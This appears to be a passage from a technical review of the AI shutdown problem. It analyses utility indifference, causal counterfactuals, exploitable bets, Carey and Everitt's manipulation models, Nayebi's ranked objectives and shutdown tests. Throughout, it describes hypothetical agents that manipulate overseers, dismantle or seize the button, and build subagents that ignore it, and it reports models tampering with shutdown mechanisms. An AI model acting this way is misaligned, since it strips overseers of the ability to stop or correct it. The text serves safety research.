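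The reader answered that U_S should attach larger losses to larger failures, so that an army that ignores the button loses far more than a crane that does. This seems right, since a single loss for every kind of failure will be too small for some and too large for others. But the loss also has to grow at least as fast as the agent's possible gains under U_N, and U_N may be mistaken in ways that make huge gains seem possible. Hudson's penalty avoids the endless testing because it depends on which action the agent takes, not on the chance that a shutdown fails. It also exceeds any possible gain if the values under the original goal have known limits.

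Whether the fourth and fifth desiderata conflict depends on what "otherwise" means in the requirement that the agent otherwise maximise U_N. Soares and colleagues point out that a true U_N-maximiser would take the defiant machinery for any gain in U_N, however small. If the agent must act exactly like one until somebody presses the button, the desiderata are incompatible whenever obedience would lower U_N. If it must maximise U_N only among plans that keep its shutdown working, they are compatible, but the agent then preserves its shutdown however much U_N it loses by doing so. Any policy between these two must specify how much U_N the agent should give up for a more reliable shutdown, and Soares and colleagues leave that open.

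Designers can sometimes avoid the choice by supplying ready-made control software that obeys the button and works at least as well as anything the agent could write. Software that ignores the button then has no advantage under U_N, so even an agent with f(a1) has no reason to prefer it. This works only for the kinds of subagent that the designers foresee.

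## What goes wrong when the button's state is imagined, not predicted

When do(press) or do(no press) sets the button from outside, the button's state does not depend on how the agent behaves or what the overseer thinks of the agent. The agent chooses its actions for these two imagined worlds but carries them out in a world where overseers press the button for reasons.

### Signs that a shutdown is coming

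A comment on *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, where Taylor set out the rule that takes the probability of a press from the agent's own policy, describes a simple case. The agent sees the result of a fair coin toss and makes either a staple or a paperclip. The button then goes down on heads and stays up on tails. A paperclip is worth α if the button goes down, a staple is worth β if it stays up, and the other two combinations are worth nothing. The agent should therefore make a paperclip on heads and a staple on tails.

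Under Taylor's rule it does not. The agent's choice cannot affect the coin, so the chance of a press is one half whatever it does, and a policy scores

½ × (α × chance of making a paperclip + β × chance of making a staple)

The coin has dropped out. With α = 6 and β = 4, the four possible policies compare as follows.

| Policy | Score under the rule | What the agent really gets |
|---|---|---|
| Always a paperclip | 3 | 3 |
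| Always a staple | 2 | 2 |
| Paperclip on heads, staple on tails | 2.5 | 5 |
| Staple on heads, paperclip on tails | 2.5 | 0 |

The agent always makes a paperclip. Even after seeing heads, it plans as if the button were equally likely to stay up or go down. If α equals β, all four policies tie, so the rule permits both the right policy and the one that is always wrong. Causal indifference with equal weights gives the same ranking.

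An overseer reaching for the button can take the place of the coin. Suppose the agent is about to start a chemical process that is worth 10 under U_N if it runs to the end and −20 under U_S if a shutdown interrupts it. Holding off is worth 0 under both. With a weight of 0.9 on no press and 0.1 on a press, starting scores 9 − 2 = 7. If the overseer then walks over to the button, making a press 99% likely, the weights stay the same and the score is still 7. The agent therefore starts the process, although the expected value of starting is now 0.1 − 19.8 = −19.7. The commenter wanted an agent that would take the approaching hand as a sign that its goal was wrong and begin a safe shutdown before doing further damage.

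Another participant replied that the agent was doing what its designers had asked. The designers want it to ignore effects that pass through the button, and the coin matters only because of the button, so the agent should ignore the coin. The commenter accepted this and said the example illustrated a further desirable property, that the agent should react to events that accompany a press without trying to influence the press.

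The reply is right about the coin, which gives the agent no other information, but an overseer's hand can. In the opening section's example, the overseer usually presses because the plan is faulty, so a hand moving towards the button raises the chance of a fault from 20% to about 69%. An agent that sees the hand and then computes E[U_N | do(no press)] still learns this, because the intervention cuts only the arrows into the button, and the hand is upstream of it. The risky plan falls in value from 8 to 3.08, and the agent drops it. So the agent responds to the hand as evidence about anything U_N counts as a fault, but ignores it as evidence that a shutdown is close. But the button exists mainly for cases where U_N itself is mistaken, and in those cases the hand is not evidence of anything U_N would count as a fault.

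The weights could depend on the evidence. *A brief note on factoring out certain variables* proposes replacing the chance of a press given the agent's action with the chance given only what the agent has observed. That chance depends on the policy the agent is assumed to follow. If designers assume random actions, which would never alarm anyone, the agent is confident that no one will press the button and makes no effort to look at it. A version suggested in the comments accounts for the agent's past actions but not the one it is considering. Under that version, the agent starts watching the button once it has done something alarming, though it may not have planned to.

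The more serious worry in the same discussion is that such an agent would want to rewrite itself. Before the overseer moves, the agent in the chemical example puts a weight of 0.1 on a press. It can foresee that, if the overseer walks over, its later self will raise the weight to 0.99 and hold off. The earlier self treats the button as independent of the overseer's walk, so it still values starting at 7 in that case and calculates that holding off would lose that 7. It therefore gains by fixing the weight at 0.1 permanently. Taylor reportedly knew of a version that reacts to warning signs, but it too was not stable under reflection.

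Conditioning and compensation do no better with the chemical process. An agent with f(a1) considers only cases without a press, and an agent with the per-observation bonus imagines ignoring the press, so both value starting the process at 10 however close the hand is to the button. Causal indifference at least counts the loss at its fixed weight, and an agent using it would not start the process if an interruption lost more than 90.

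### Selling the agent a bet on its own button

An agent that plans with the wrong probability of a press will also accept bad bets. In the 2014 online discussion of the paper by Soares and colleagues, one reader tested Nate Soares's hybrid, which credits the agent after a press with U_S plus E[U_N | do(no press)]. Suppose the overseer is certain to press, and someone offers the agent a deal in which it gives up 1 unit of U_N now and gets 2 units if there is no press.

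The agent's answer depends on how the deal defines "no press". Soares separated the agent's observation into two parts, a signal that reads "pressed" or "not pressed" and everything else the agent sees, including what the people in the room are doing. The intervention sets only the signal. If the deal pays when the people do not physically press, the agent imagines the signal at "not pressed" but still expects them to press, so it expects to lose 1 and refuses. If the deal pays when the signal reads "not pressed", the same calculation gives −1 + 2 = +1, so the agent accepts and loses 1 every time. Soares agreed that this was a flaw. Anyone can influence such an agent by promising it great things in a world where people press the button and the signal fails to register it, and the promise never has to be kept because that world never arrives.

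The other constructions have the same kind of weakness. Suppose the overseer presses with probability 0.9, the agent pays 1 and may receive 2, and only U_N counts the money. The published formulas then give these values for accepting.

| | Pays if the overseer doesn't press | Pays if the signal reads "not pressed" | Pays if the agent keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|
| True expected value | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
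| f(a1) | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Causal indifference, signal set from outside | −0.8 | +1 | +1 |
| Per-observation bonus, corrigibility transformation | −0.8 | −0.8 | +1 |

Conditioning on no press does worst, because the cases without a press are also cases where the overseer did not reach for the button. Agents compensated for a goal they could have kept pursuing predict the press and value bets on it correctly. But they imagine refusing to stop, so they accept a bet that they will still be running.

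Soares tentatively proposed that the agent plan as though nothing in the world responds to the signal. It would then refuse the bet, because it would assume that the other party could not see the signal or base a payment on it. He thought this would be very difficult to set up and "horribly hacky". One difficulty is that the agent itself must respond to the signal. A bettor who can't read the signal can still see whether the agent has stopped, so the agent would also have to ignore the effects of its own shutdown. The reader who found the flaw considered a rule against deals that exist only because of some feature of the agent's algorithm, but judged it too rigid and wondered about a probabilistic version.

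The same objection came back a decade later in the comments on *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, which describes an agent made of two subagents that each assume a different state of the button. The combined agent bets as if the button's state were independent of the person who controls it, so it loses money to anyone who knows better. One reply suggested that this might not be fatal, since corrigible agents will probably be inefficient in some ways. It proposed adding a third subagent that uses the original model of the world, doesn't care what the agent does, and only tries to profit on the internal betting market. Its trades would move the agent's odds back towards the truth. Nobody in the exchange could say whether they would also bring back the incentive to influence the button, but they might, because the false odds are what removed that incentive.

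Another commenter there argued that the approach violates the terms of the problem, because a good solution should not make the agent less capable, and acting on false beliefs does. Soares and colleagues had instead tried to build the utility function so that an agent with accurate beliefs would behave as desired. Taylor's die, which makes the mechanism jam or trigger the button in rare cases, formally meets the demand for accurate beliefs. The agent knows the real odds but gets no utility in ordinary cases. It still makes the same bad bets, so accurate beliefs alone don't solve the problem.

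### Which link to cut

A shutdown normally begins when the overseer comes to want the agent stopped. Someone then presses the button, and a wire carries the signal to the agent. Designers can set any one of these events by intervention. The agent then treats everything before that event as irrelevant to whether it will be shut down, but still has a reason to influence everything after it.

Suppose each of three measures would save the agent 1 unit of U_N: cutting the wire, moving the button into a locked vault, and withholding alarming information from the overseer. U_S gives 0 for stopping after a press and −100 for carrying on. With equal weights, the measures change the agent's score as follows.

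| Set from outside | Cut the wire | Lock the button away | Keep the overseer uninformed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The signal | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| The physical button | −99 | +1 | +1 |
| The overseer's wish to stop the agent | −99 | −99 | +1 |

Setting the signal is the easiest option to implement, because the signal is inside the agent, but it protects the least. One critic of Wentworth and Lorell's design pointed out that because the subagents assume the signal always arrives, they would agree to make copies of the agent without the part that receives it, and the button would have no effect on those copies.

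The reply was that the design sets the button's state, not the signal. Each subagent is then sure that the button is in the state it prefers, so each wants an accurate reading and neither would damage the wire. But neither needs the overseer. A commenter asked whether the U_S subagent would veto removing the button, and the answer was that it would not, because it assumes the button will be pressed anyway. The hope is only that the U_N subagent won't bother to remove a button that it expects to stay unpressed. Another critic noted that both subagents would be glad to have the button in a high-security vault, surrounded by sensors and with no people nearby, because people might cut the wires or stand in front of the camera.

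Setting the state of the physical button creates a further difficulty. In *Two problems with causal-counterfactual utility indifference*, U_N applies to cases where the mechanism jams and the button won't go down. An overseer who wants the agent off and finds the button stuck may resort to bombs. The agent therefore gains by preparing for people who have tried the button, failed, and turned to something worse. Taylor considers telling people not to use bombs when the button sticks, but calls this brittle and unrealistic.

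*Stop button towards a causal solution* proposes intervening on whether people want to stop the agent, instead of on the button itself. The agent is scored on its ordinary goal as if people never wanted to stop it, and on whether the button is pressed and it stops as a result, as if they did. Cutting the wire or locking the door would lower the second score, so the agent has a reason to keep the button working and within reach. It still has a slight reason to guard against accidental presses, since those can happen even when nobody wants to stop it.

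A critic doubted that this would work when people really wanted a shutdown. The agent could lock the doors, reasoning that people wanted it off because of what they had seen and that only a wish set from outside counted. The proposal's author answered that if people already want to stop the agent, setting their wish to that value changes nothing, so a plan that locks them out scores badly whatever made them want a shutdown. This answer is correct for an agent that really maximises the formula. The critic's remaining worry was about an agent trained in simulations where people's wishes are fixed. It might notice that nobody was fixing them in the real world and conclude that the formula no longer applied. It might also learn to do something frightening as a test, because people who stay calm must have had their wishes fixed. These are objections to the training more than to the choice of variable.

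None of the choices in the table protects the overseer in the last column, who would have wanted a shutdown if told the facts, because the agent takes the overseer's wish as given.

### A fixed point over ten steps

Taylor's rule makes the imagined odds of a press match how often the overseer presses, but this helps little. The ten-step paperclip game, in which the overseer presses after the eighth paperclip, is an example. The table gives each plan's score when the chance of a press is p, counting paperclips if the overseer doesn't press and steps spent shut down if the overseer does.

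| Plan | If no press comes | If a press comes after step 8 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once | 0 | 10 | 10p |
| Make n paperclips (1 to 8), then shut down | n | 10 − n | 10p + (1 − 2p)n |
| Make 9 unless a press comes first | 9 | 2 | 9 − 7p |
| Make 10 unless a press comes first | 10 | 2 | 10 − 8p |

Destroying the button or pressing it wastes a step, so neither is ever best. When p is low, the agent does best to aim for ten paperclips, but then the overseer is certain to press. When p is high, it does best to shut down at once, and then no press comes. Neither policy is consistent with its own odds. They balance where 10p = 10 − 8p, which gives p = 5/9 and so the mixture of five parts work to four parts immediate shutdown. Both plans then score 50/9, or about 5.56, while aiming for nine scores 46/9 and making eight and then stopping scores 42/9. (Taylor's post gives a utility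 of 9 for shutting down at once if a press comes, but by its own definition the figure is 10.)

The real payoff is much lower. When the agent aims for ten paperclips, the overseer stops it after eight, and it gets 2 for the two steps it spends shut down. When it shuts down at once, the overseer doesn't press the button and the agent has no paperclips, so it gets 0. The average is 5/9 × 2 = 10/9, about 1.1, which is a fifth of the score. Most of the 5.56 comes from two outcomes that never occur: ten paperclips without a press, and ten steps of shutdown after a press. An agent that made seven paperclips and then stopped would really get 7, without touching the button.

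A real agent built this way would also be hard to predict, because it would work every time if it estimated the odds slightly too low and never work if it estimated them slightly too high. An agent with a fixed weight of one half on a press after step 8 scores 6 for working and 5 for shutting down, so it works until the overseer stops it, which is probably what the overseer wanted. Taylor looked for a rule that would keep the agent from making more paperclips after a press, but did not find one that was stable under reflection.

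The two-subagent design has its own problem with repeated steps. One commenter imagined the U_N subagent proposing a contract under which a press in the first round would give the U_S subagent permanent control, and no press would give it to the U_N subagent. The U_S subagent accepts because it is certain of an immediate press. No press comes, because nothing alarming has happened yet, and from then on a U_N-maximiser runs the agent and has no reason to keep the button. The extended version, with one subagent for each time at which a first press could come, blocks this contract because, for example, the subagent for round five expects no press in round one and would refuse to sign.

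### How much weight the real world gets

Arbital reports a suspicion that an agent with Olah and Taylor's rule would misbehave because it assigns the actual world a probability at or near zero. The opening section's example of an overseer who presses the button for nine in ten faulty plans and one in ten sound plans illustrates how the intervention affects the odds.

| Situation | Real probability | do() with equal weights | do(no press) alone |
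|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty plan, press | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Faulty plan, no press | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Sound plan, press | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Sound plan, no press | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

If the agent puts all the weight on no press, it gives zero probability to worlds where a shutdown happens, which make up a quarter of real cases. Giving both states some weight prevents this but still omits the link between faults and presses. The agent then treats most shutdowns as interrupting sound plans, when 69% actually interrupt faulty ones.

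Imagining the press instead of predicting it can lead an agent to prepare the wrong shutdown. Suppose it must choose a shutdown routine in advance. A quick routine is worth 0 under U_S if the plan is sound and −100 if it is faulty, while a careful one is worth −30 either way. Under do(press), the quick routine has an expected value of −20, so the agent chooses it. But a real press is evidence that the plan is faulty, and given one, the quick routine's expected value is about −69. The fixed-weight rule that conditions on the press would therefore choose the careful routine. The same use of evidence lets an agent using that rule gain from the coin and the arm. An agent with f(a1) or the per-observation bonus doesn't avoid the problem, because it ignores U_S when it chooses its first action.

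The problem gets worse once the agent has seen something the button caused. Wentworth and Lorell's subagents each take an expectation given an imagined button state and the agent's real observations. Suppose a lamp always lights when the button is pressed and also lights by mistake 1% of the time. If the prior probability of a press is 0.5, seeing the lamp on raises it to 0.99. The U_N subagent, which assumes the button was not pressed, concludes that the lamp is broken and might spend money on repairs. If the lamp never lit by mistake, the observation would have probability zero and the expectation would be undefined, as it was for Armstrong's offset when the agent could predict the chance event. One commenter asked how a subagent could keep working in a world that contradicts its assumption, and another worried that the error would spread to its other beliefs. Wentworth's side conceded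 that the subagents must be badly mistaken about the button, but replied that every causal decision theorist plans with a model it does not literally believe.

Later work on indifference kept the causal reading. *Translation counterfactual* uses a rare event that forces or blocks a press, and objects to fixing the odds and then conditioning because the result does not correspond to a true utility function. In the discussion of *The best value indifference method so far*, the post's author came to agree that the causal version is unbiased and uninfluenceable, while the evidential one is neither. Roughly, unbiased means the agent can't shift the choice between its two utility functions on average, and uninfluenceable means it can't shift the choice at all. These properties concern the agent's motives, so they are compatible with Taylor's complaint about the quality of its plans. Taylor traced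 both the bad bets and the bombs to the agent disregarding nearly all the actual probability, which gives it strange beliefs about how the button relates to what people intend. Taylor would have preferred a form of indifference that uses no causal counterfactual, real or simulated by a rare event, but was quite unsure whether one exists.

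## Whether an agent with no wish to influence the overseer leaves the overseer in control

Indifference removes the agent's reason to interfere with the overseer, but the overseer can still lose control because the agent can disable a shutdown button or impair the overseer's judgement without intending to.

### Influence as a side effect

In the 2014 online discussion of the paper by Soares and colleagues, a reader imagined programmers who press the button with a remote-controlled robotic arm. An agent that wants paperclips takes the arm apart for its metal. Nobody can then press the button, though the agent wasn't trying to resist shutdown. Nate Soares replied that this was the problem of Theorem 6, which explains why the agent builds machinery that ignores the button. The reader answered that the problem is wider, since the agent creates no subagent here. The reader added that it remains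 even if the metal is worthless, because the agent is then indifferent to whether the arm is dismantled. Programmers could have U_N penalise dismantling the arm, but they want a button because they don't trust U_N.

Most of the earlier examples assumed that interference slightly reduces the agent's utility. Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) disputes this, because the agent might gain slightly by using the button's hardware or computing resources for another purpose. Keeping the agent exactly indifferent between shutting down and carrying on doesn't help either, since its preferred action is then often undefined.

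Indifference also affects what the agent tries to learn. In a discussion of his paper, Holtman described an agent that becomes aware that people may be planning to press the button. Knowing their motives would help an agent that wanted to stop or delay them, but this agent doesn't want to, so it has no reason to find out why they are worried unless U_N gives it one. One advantage is that the agent collects less of the knowledge that manipulation requires. But the people's reasons may be the best available evidence that U_N is wrong, and the agent will not look for them. Holtman treats learning what people value as a separate safety layer that the button cannot replace.

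He also gives a harmless case of influence. The factory agent might start a hobby club where people enjoy building petrol engines, which the agent then uses in its cars. A ban on all influence would forbid the club too.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a more harmful case, in which an agent plans in a deliberately altered model of the world and so has no direct incentive to protect its button. In that model, the agent may still find that threatening to kill everyone who doesn't help make paperclips would get it more of them. It gains nothing by trying to control the button if the overseers would always reach it first, but if the agent has a good chance of getting there before them, its best plan can begin with seizing the button.

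### Three agents that fail their overseers

Carey and Everitt give small models in which utility indifference, causal indifference and learning the overseer's preferences each fail. The paper's formulas for these models do not quite reproduce its reported averages, so the values below are chosen to fit the behaviour it describes.

In the first model, an overseer is equally likely to want the agent running or stopped. Running is worth 3 to an overseer who wants it and −4 to one who doesn't, and a shutdown is worth 0 to either. If the agent leaves the overseer alone, they ask for a shutdown exactly when they want one. If the agent manipulates them, they ask for one with probability 1/2, whatever they want, and the agent gains a small amount γ under U_N. Suppose running is worth 1 to the agent.

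A utility-indifferent agent maximises its expected utility given that the button is not pressed. That utility is 1 + γ if it manipulates the overseer and 1 if it doesn't, so it manipulates. A causally indifferent agent makes the same choice, because the shutdown term it adds is the same for both actions. Both agents then obey every request. The overseer averages 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 if left alone and 0.25 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = −0.25 if manipulated, which is worse than with an agent that always shuts down.

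Each agent manipulates the overseer to get γ, and would do so even if γ were one millionth. Neither gains from the overseer's confusion itself. The per-observation bonus and the corrigibility transformation lead to the same choice, because they also rank first actions by what an agent would get under U_N if it continued operating.

In the first model, an agent that uses cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) to learn and pursue the overseer's utility would leave the overseer alone. Carey and Everitt's second model has an operator who wants a shutdown, task A or task B, each with probability one third. The task they want is worth 1, the other task −1 and a shutdown 0. Manipulation adds 0.1 whenever the agent keeps running, but it shifts the operator's request one or two places along that list, depending on the operator. An agent that knows the size of the shift can recover the original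 request.

| Agent's policy | Request moves one place | Request moves two places |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulate, then undo a shift of one | 0.73 | −0.6 |
| Manipulate, then undo a shift of two | −0.6 | 0.73 |
| Leave the operator alone and obey | 0.67 | 0.67 |

With these numbers, an agent that is more than 95% sure of the shift manipulates the operator and translates the request. If it is wrong, the operator ends up worse off than if the agent had shut down. The two operators want the same things and differ only in how they react to manipulation, so the agent can know their values in general and still misread every request.

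Carey and Everitt also prove that a CIRL agent does stop whenever stopping would be better, under four demanding conditions. The agent must be able to infer the overseer's values with certainty, control whether it shuts down, and know everything the overseer has seen, and the overseer must never ask for a needless shutdown. The off-switch game is a simple model of an agent that can let a person switch it off. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), the game's main lesson is that the agent permits this only if it is uncertain about its own utility function and treats the person's decision as evidence about that function. Later work found that private information can lead even an agent with the right goal to resist shutdown.

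### The bridging assumption

Propositions 16 and 17 state when each kind of indifference produces a shutdown instructable agent. Both assume that an agent that follows the indifference objective also leaves the overseer vigilant, meaning that the overseer asks for a shutdown whenever shutting down would be better. This assumption excludes the first model. Carey and Everitt call it a bridging assumption because it connects what the agent wants to what the overseer will do.

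The assumption doesn't require the agent to be informative, since an overseer who learns nothing and stops every doubtful plan is still vigilant. An overseer who takes silence as good news or believes false reports may not be vigilant, because vigilance depends on the agent's real policy rather than on what the overseer thinks it is. An overseer who sees the danger but is too tired or too fond of the agent to act on it isn't vigilant either.

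Designers therefore have to ask whether the things that raise U_N also impair the overseer's judgement. For the chatbot that earns utility for every minute of conversation, they almost always do, because absorbing the user makes conversations longer even when nobody was going to end them. In a car factory whose inspectors use their own instruments, an agent maximising U_N has much less reason to affect anyone's judgement. Whether the assumption holds therefore depends on the task and the people involved, and a proof about the algorithm cannot establish it in advance.

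Designers could lower the utility that U_N assigns to manipulation until γ is negative. This takes a smaller penalty with indifference than with the plain switch, because an indifferent agent gains only γ, while a plain U_N-maximiser might gain a great deal by avoiding shutdown and the penalty would have to exceed that gain. But the designers would still need a definition of manipulation that covers whatever the agent might do, and the original attraction of indifference was avoiding the need for one.

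### Using a utility function nobody can write down

The policy-level definitions directly rule out the harm in the first model, but they use U, the overseer's true utility. Designers wanted a correctable agent because they could not specify U. If they had U, they could build an agent that maximises it, and instructions would be unnecessary or at least much less useful. Carey and Everitt raise this objection themselves and accept that an algorithm that takes the true utility function as input would not be a satisfactory solution.

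The objection is strongest against their own algorithm, constrained optimisation. The agent chooses the policy with the highest E[R] among those that meet the three constraints of shutdown instructability: obedience, vigilance and caution.

R can be any utility function, including a mistaken U_N. If any policy meets the constraints, the policy the algorithm selects is by definition shutdown instructable. In the first model, manipulation violates the vigilance constraint, so the agent gives up γ and the overseer gets 1.5. This holds however large γ is, because the agent cannot violate a constraint to increase R.

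The algorithm requires the probability, under every policy, that the overseer will remain vigilant. If this probability is estimated, a search for high R will favour policies for which the estimate is wrong, which is the familiar problem with penalties. Real machinery can always fail to stop, so there may be no policy that meets the constraints exactly.

Carey and Everitt answer that existing methods might approximate vigilance and caution without full knowledge of U. For vigilance, AI advisers could debate a plan's merits in front of the overseer. Designers could also train the agent to spell out its plan's consequences, use indifference methods to remove an incentive to lie, and inspect the inside of the network to detect lies. For caution, designers could penalise large or irreversible effects, which doesn't require a precise account of what people value. Carey and Everitt expect some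 of these methods to fall short, since their theorem requires vigilance with probability 1. They regard the definition as a target for such methods.

This seems a fair defence of the definition, though not of the algorithm taken literally. A definition can refer to U without anybody writing U into a machine, just as the word "fault" can refer to problems that designers have not yet found. An overseer can often judge afterwards that they should have stopped the agent, even if they could not have stated the rule beforehand.

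Obedience depends on what counts as shutting down, but not on U. Carey and Everitt suggest that, ideally, the agent would stop influencing the world and responsibly hand control back.

### Trying to manipulate, and succeeding

Shutdown instructability concerns how an agent behaves, while the informal definition of Soares and colleagues partly concerns what the agent tries to do. An agent can satisfy either definition without satisfying the other.

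| Case | Does the agent try to manipulate? | Is the overseer still vigilant and obeyed? |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the robotic arm apart for its metal | No | No |
| Lies to avoid shutdown, but the overseer sees through it and stops the agent | Yes | Yes |
| Cures cancer and manipulates the overseer into providing more computing power | Yes | Yes |

A ban on trying to manipulate rules out the last two agents but allows the first. Shutdown instructability rules out the first and allows the other two if they are also cautious. An agent that meets this condition can still influence the overseer's mood, their preferences or their instructions about anything except shutdown, as long as it does enough good to make continuing worthwhile.

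The behavioural definition is easier to test from outside, since a test for intention needs a formal account of intention and a way to establish which effects the agent was aiming at. The third case shows what testers miss by leaving intention out. Raelifin argues in an online discussion that obedience emerges from corrigibility and is not part of its definition, and that training focused on doing what people mean could produce agents that subtly manipulate them while obeying. On this view, an agent can pass a behavioural test for the wrong reasons, which will affect what it does in situations nobody tested.

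Giving an agent the aim of preserving people's power doesn't guarantee that they keep control either. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), a robot with this aim can enable or disable a pause button and a destroy button. The robot keeps both buttons working for some values of the model's parameters, but only the pause button for others.

### Ranked objectives

Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* replaces the single utility function with five objectives and gives the more important ones larger weights. It avoids any calculation about what would happen if the button were or were not pressed. In its version of the off-switch game, the assistant sends a message and then either acts at once and disables the switch, or waits for approval, or turns itself off. If it waits, a person replies "on" or "off". The weights in the table are an example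 that satisfies Nayebi's conditions.

| Objective | Score | Example weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | 1 for waiting, −1 for acting or turning itself off | 1 |
| Access to the switch | 0 if the switch is as likely to work as before, less if that chance changes | 0.8 |
| Truthfulness | 1 if every statement is true, −1 otherwise | 0.6 |
| Low impact | 0 if a set of side goals is as attainable as before, down to −1 | 0.5 |
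| The task | Between −10 and 10 | 0.01 |

If the assistant waits but does as badly as possible on everything else, it scores 1 − 0.6 − 0.5 − 0.1 = −0.2. If it acts without approval and does as well as possible on everything else, it scores −1 + 0.6 + 0.1 = −0.3. Waiting is therefore always better. Similar comparisons show that the assistant tells the truth and chooses the option with the least impact. Nayebi doesn't need to compensate the assistant for a press, because it gets the same points for waiting whatever the person replies. The weights are possible because the task score is limited. The plain switch had no such limit, so a programmer had to foresee what the agent could achieve.

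The low-impact objective still uses a counterfactual, since it compares the state of the world the assistant expects after a move with the state it would expect if it had done nothing.

The person's reply does come into the last objective, and this leaves a gap. Once the first four objectives are satisfied, the assistant chooses the true message that maximises its expected task score, including the chance that the person will reply "on". Suppose it is true both that a plan failed its latest test and that nine in ten similar plans have worked. If reporting either fact has equally little impact, and the task score favours going ahead, the assistant will mention the nine in ten rather than the failure. Nayebi notes that a true message can omit crucial information and relies on the low-impact objective to prevent harm from this. That works only if the two messages affect the side goals differently.

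Theorem 1 proves the result exactly for one round. Theorem 2 allows for objectives that the assistant has learned imperfectly, and bounds the chance of a violation by a constant times the combined error. For the weights above and a smallest impact penalty of 0.5, the constant is 32, so a combined error of 0.001 allows violations in up to 3.2% of cases.

Theorem 3 covers many rounds and assistants that create others with the same five objectives. Its guarantee is weaker because the advantage of behaving well now must exceed anything the assistant could gain in later rounds, which contain the same large safety rewards. If the assistant values each round at least half as much as the one before, raising the weight on deference raises the possible later gain at least as fast as the present advantage. Nayebi proposes limiting ("clipping") rewards in that case. Clipping only the task reward would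 not be enough, because the later safety rewards are in the same sum. The theorem also tracks gradual loss of control with a meter that runs from 0 to 1. Over 25 rounds, its upper bound on the chance that the meter passes 0.9 is about 98%, so it gives little assurance that the overseer stays in control.

An agent's lack of any wish to influence the overseer does not make the overseer vigilant. Nayebi proves that corrigibility and benefit are independent, using an example in which the overseer always replies "on" to an assistant whose task is worth −2 to them, although stopping would be worth −1. The assistant waits for the reply and tells the truth, but still does harm. To show that people benefit, Nayebi assumes vigilance and caution, as Carey and Everitt do. The workshop version of *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* claims a complete formal solution only "in the off-switch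 game", which is an important qualification.

### Evidence that could separate the two kinds of definition

Most current tests measure obedience. *ShutdownMod* (2026) takes recorded runs of AI agents, from existing benchmarks and developers' sessions, and inserts a shutdown request at different points, so testers don't have to write a new task for every test. Using fresh recordings also makes it less likely that a model has seen the scenario in training. This method complements 2026 experiments in which some models tampered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task.

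Inserting a request implements do(H = 0), because the tester makes the request whether or not an overseer would have. For the same reason, the method doesn't measure the overseer's vigilance, and an agent that had lulled its overseer into never making a request could pass every replay. Tampering doesn't distinguish the definitions either, because both count it as a violation.

A more informative experiment would use cases in which the definitions disagree. Researchers could train agents with an indifference objective on tasks where misleading or distracting people brings a small gain under U_N, and vary the size of the gain. Some overseers would work with these agents and others with agents that report honestly. Reviewers with complete records would then decide when each overseer should have asked for a shutdown. They would have to judge what was good for the overseer in each recorded case,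 but they wouldn't need a general formula for it. The results would need careful interpretation, because users' preferences drifted even under random recommendations in the simulated article recommender that Farquhar and colleagues tested.

If an agent obeys in 3,000 independent tests, a tester can be 95% confident only that it disobeys less than about once in 1,000 times, but the definition requires that it never disobey. Nayebi proves that no procedure can decide, for every agent and environment, whether a violation will ever occur, because such a procedure would solve the halting problem. Checking for violations within a limited number of steps is still feasible. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) examines when good behaviour in one setting carries over to another, but it uses a weaker definition that lets an agent resist shutdown for a while if it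 stops later.

An argument from incentives could cover untested settings, but only if the agent has the objective assumed in the proof. For a trained network, researchers would have to establish this from its behaviour or internal workings. If they could, and overseers of indifferent agents kept requesting shutdown at the right times across many tasks, designers could rely on the bridging assumption and leave U out. If the overseers' judgement worsened as the gain from misleading them grew, designers would need a separate constraint on vigilance in addition to indifference, with an estimate of vigilance that a capable agent could not exploit.
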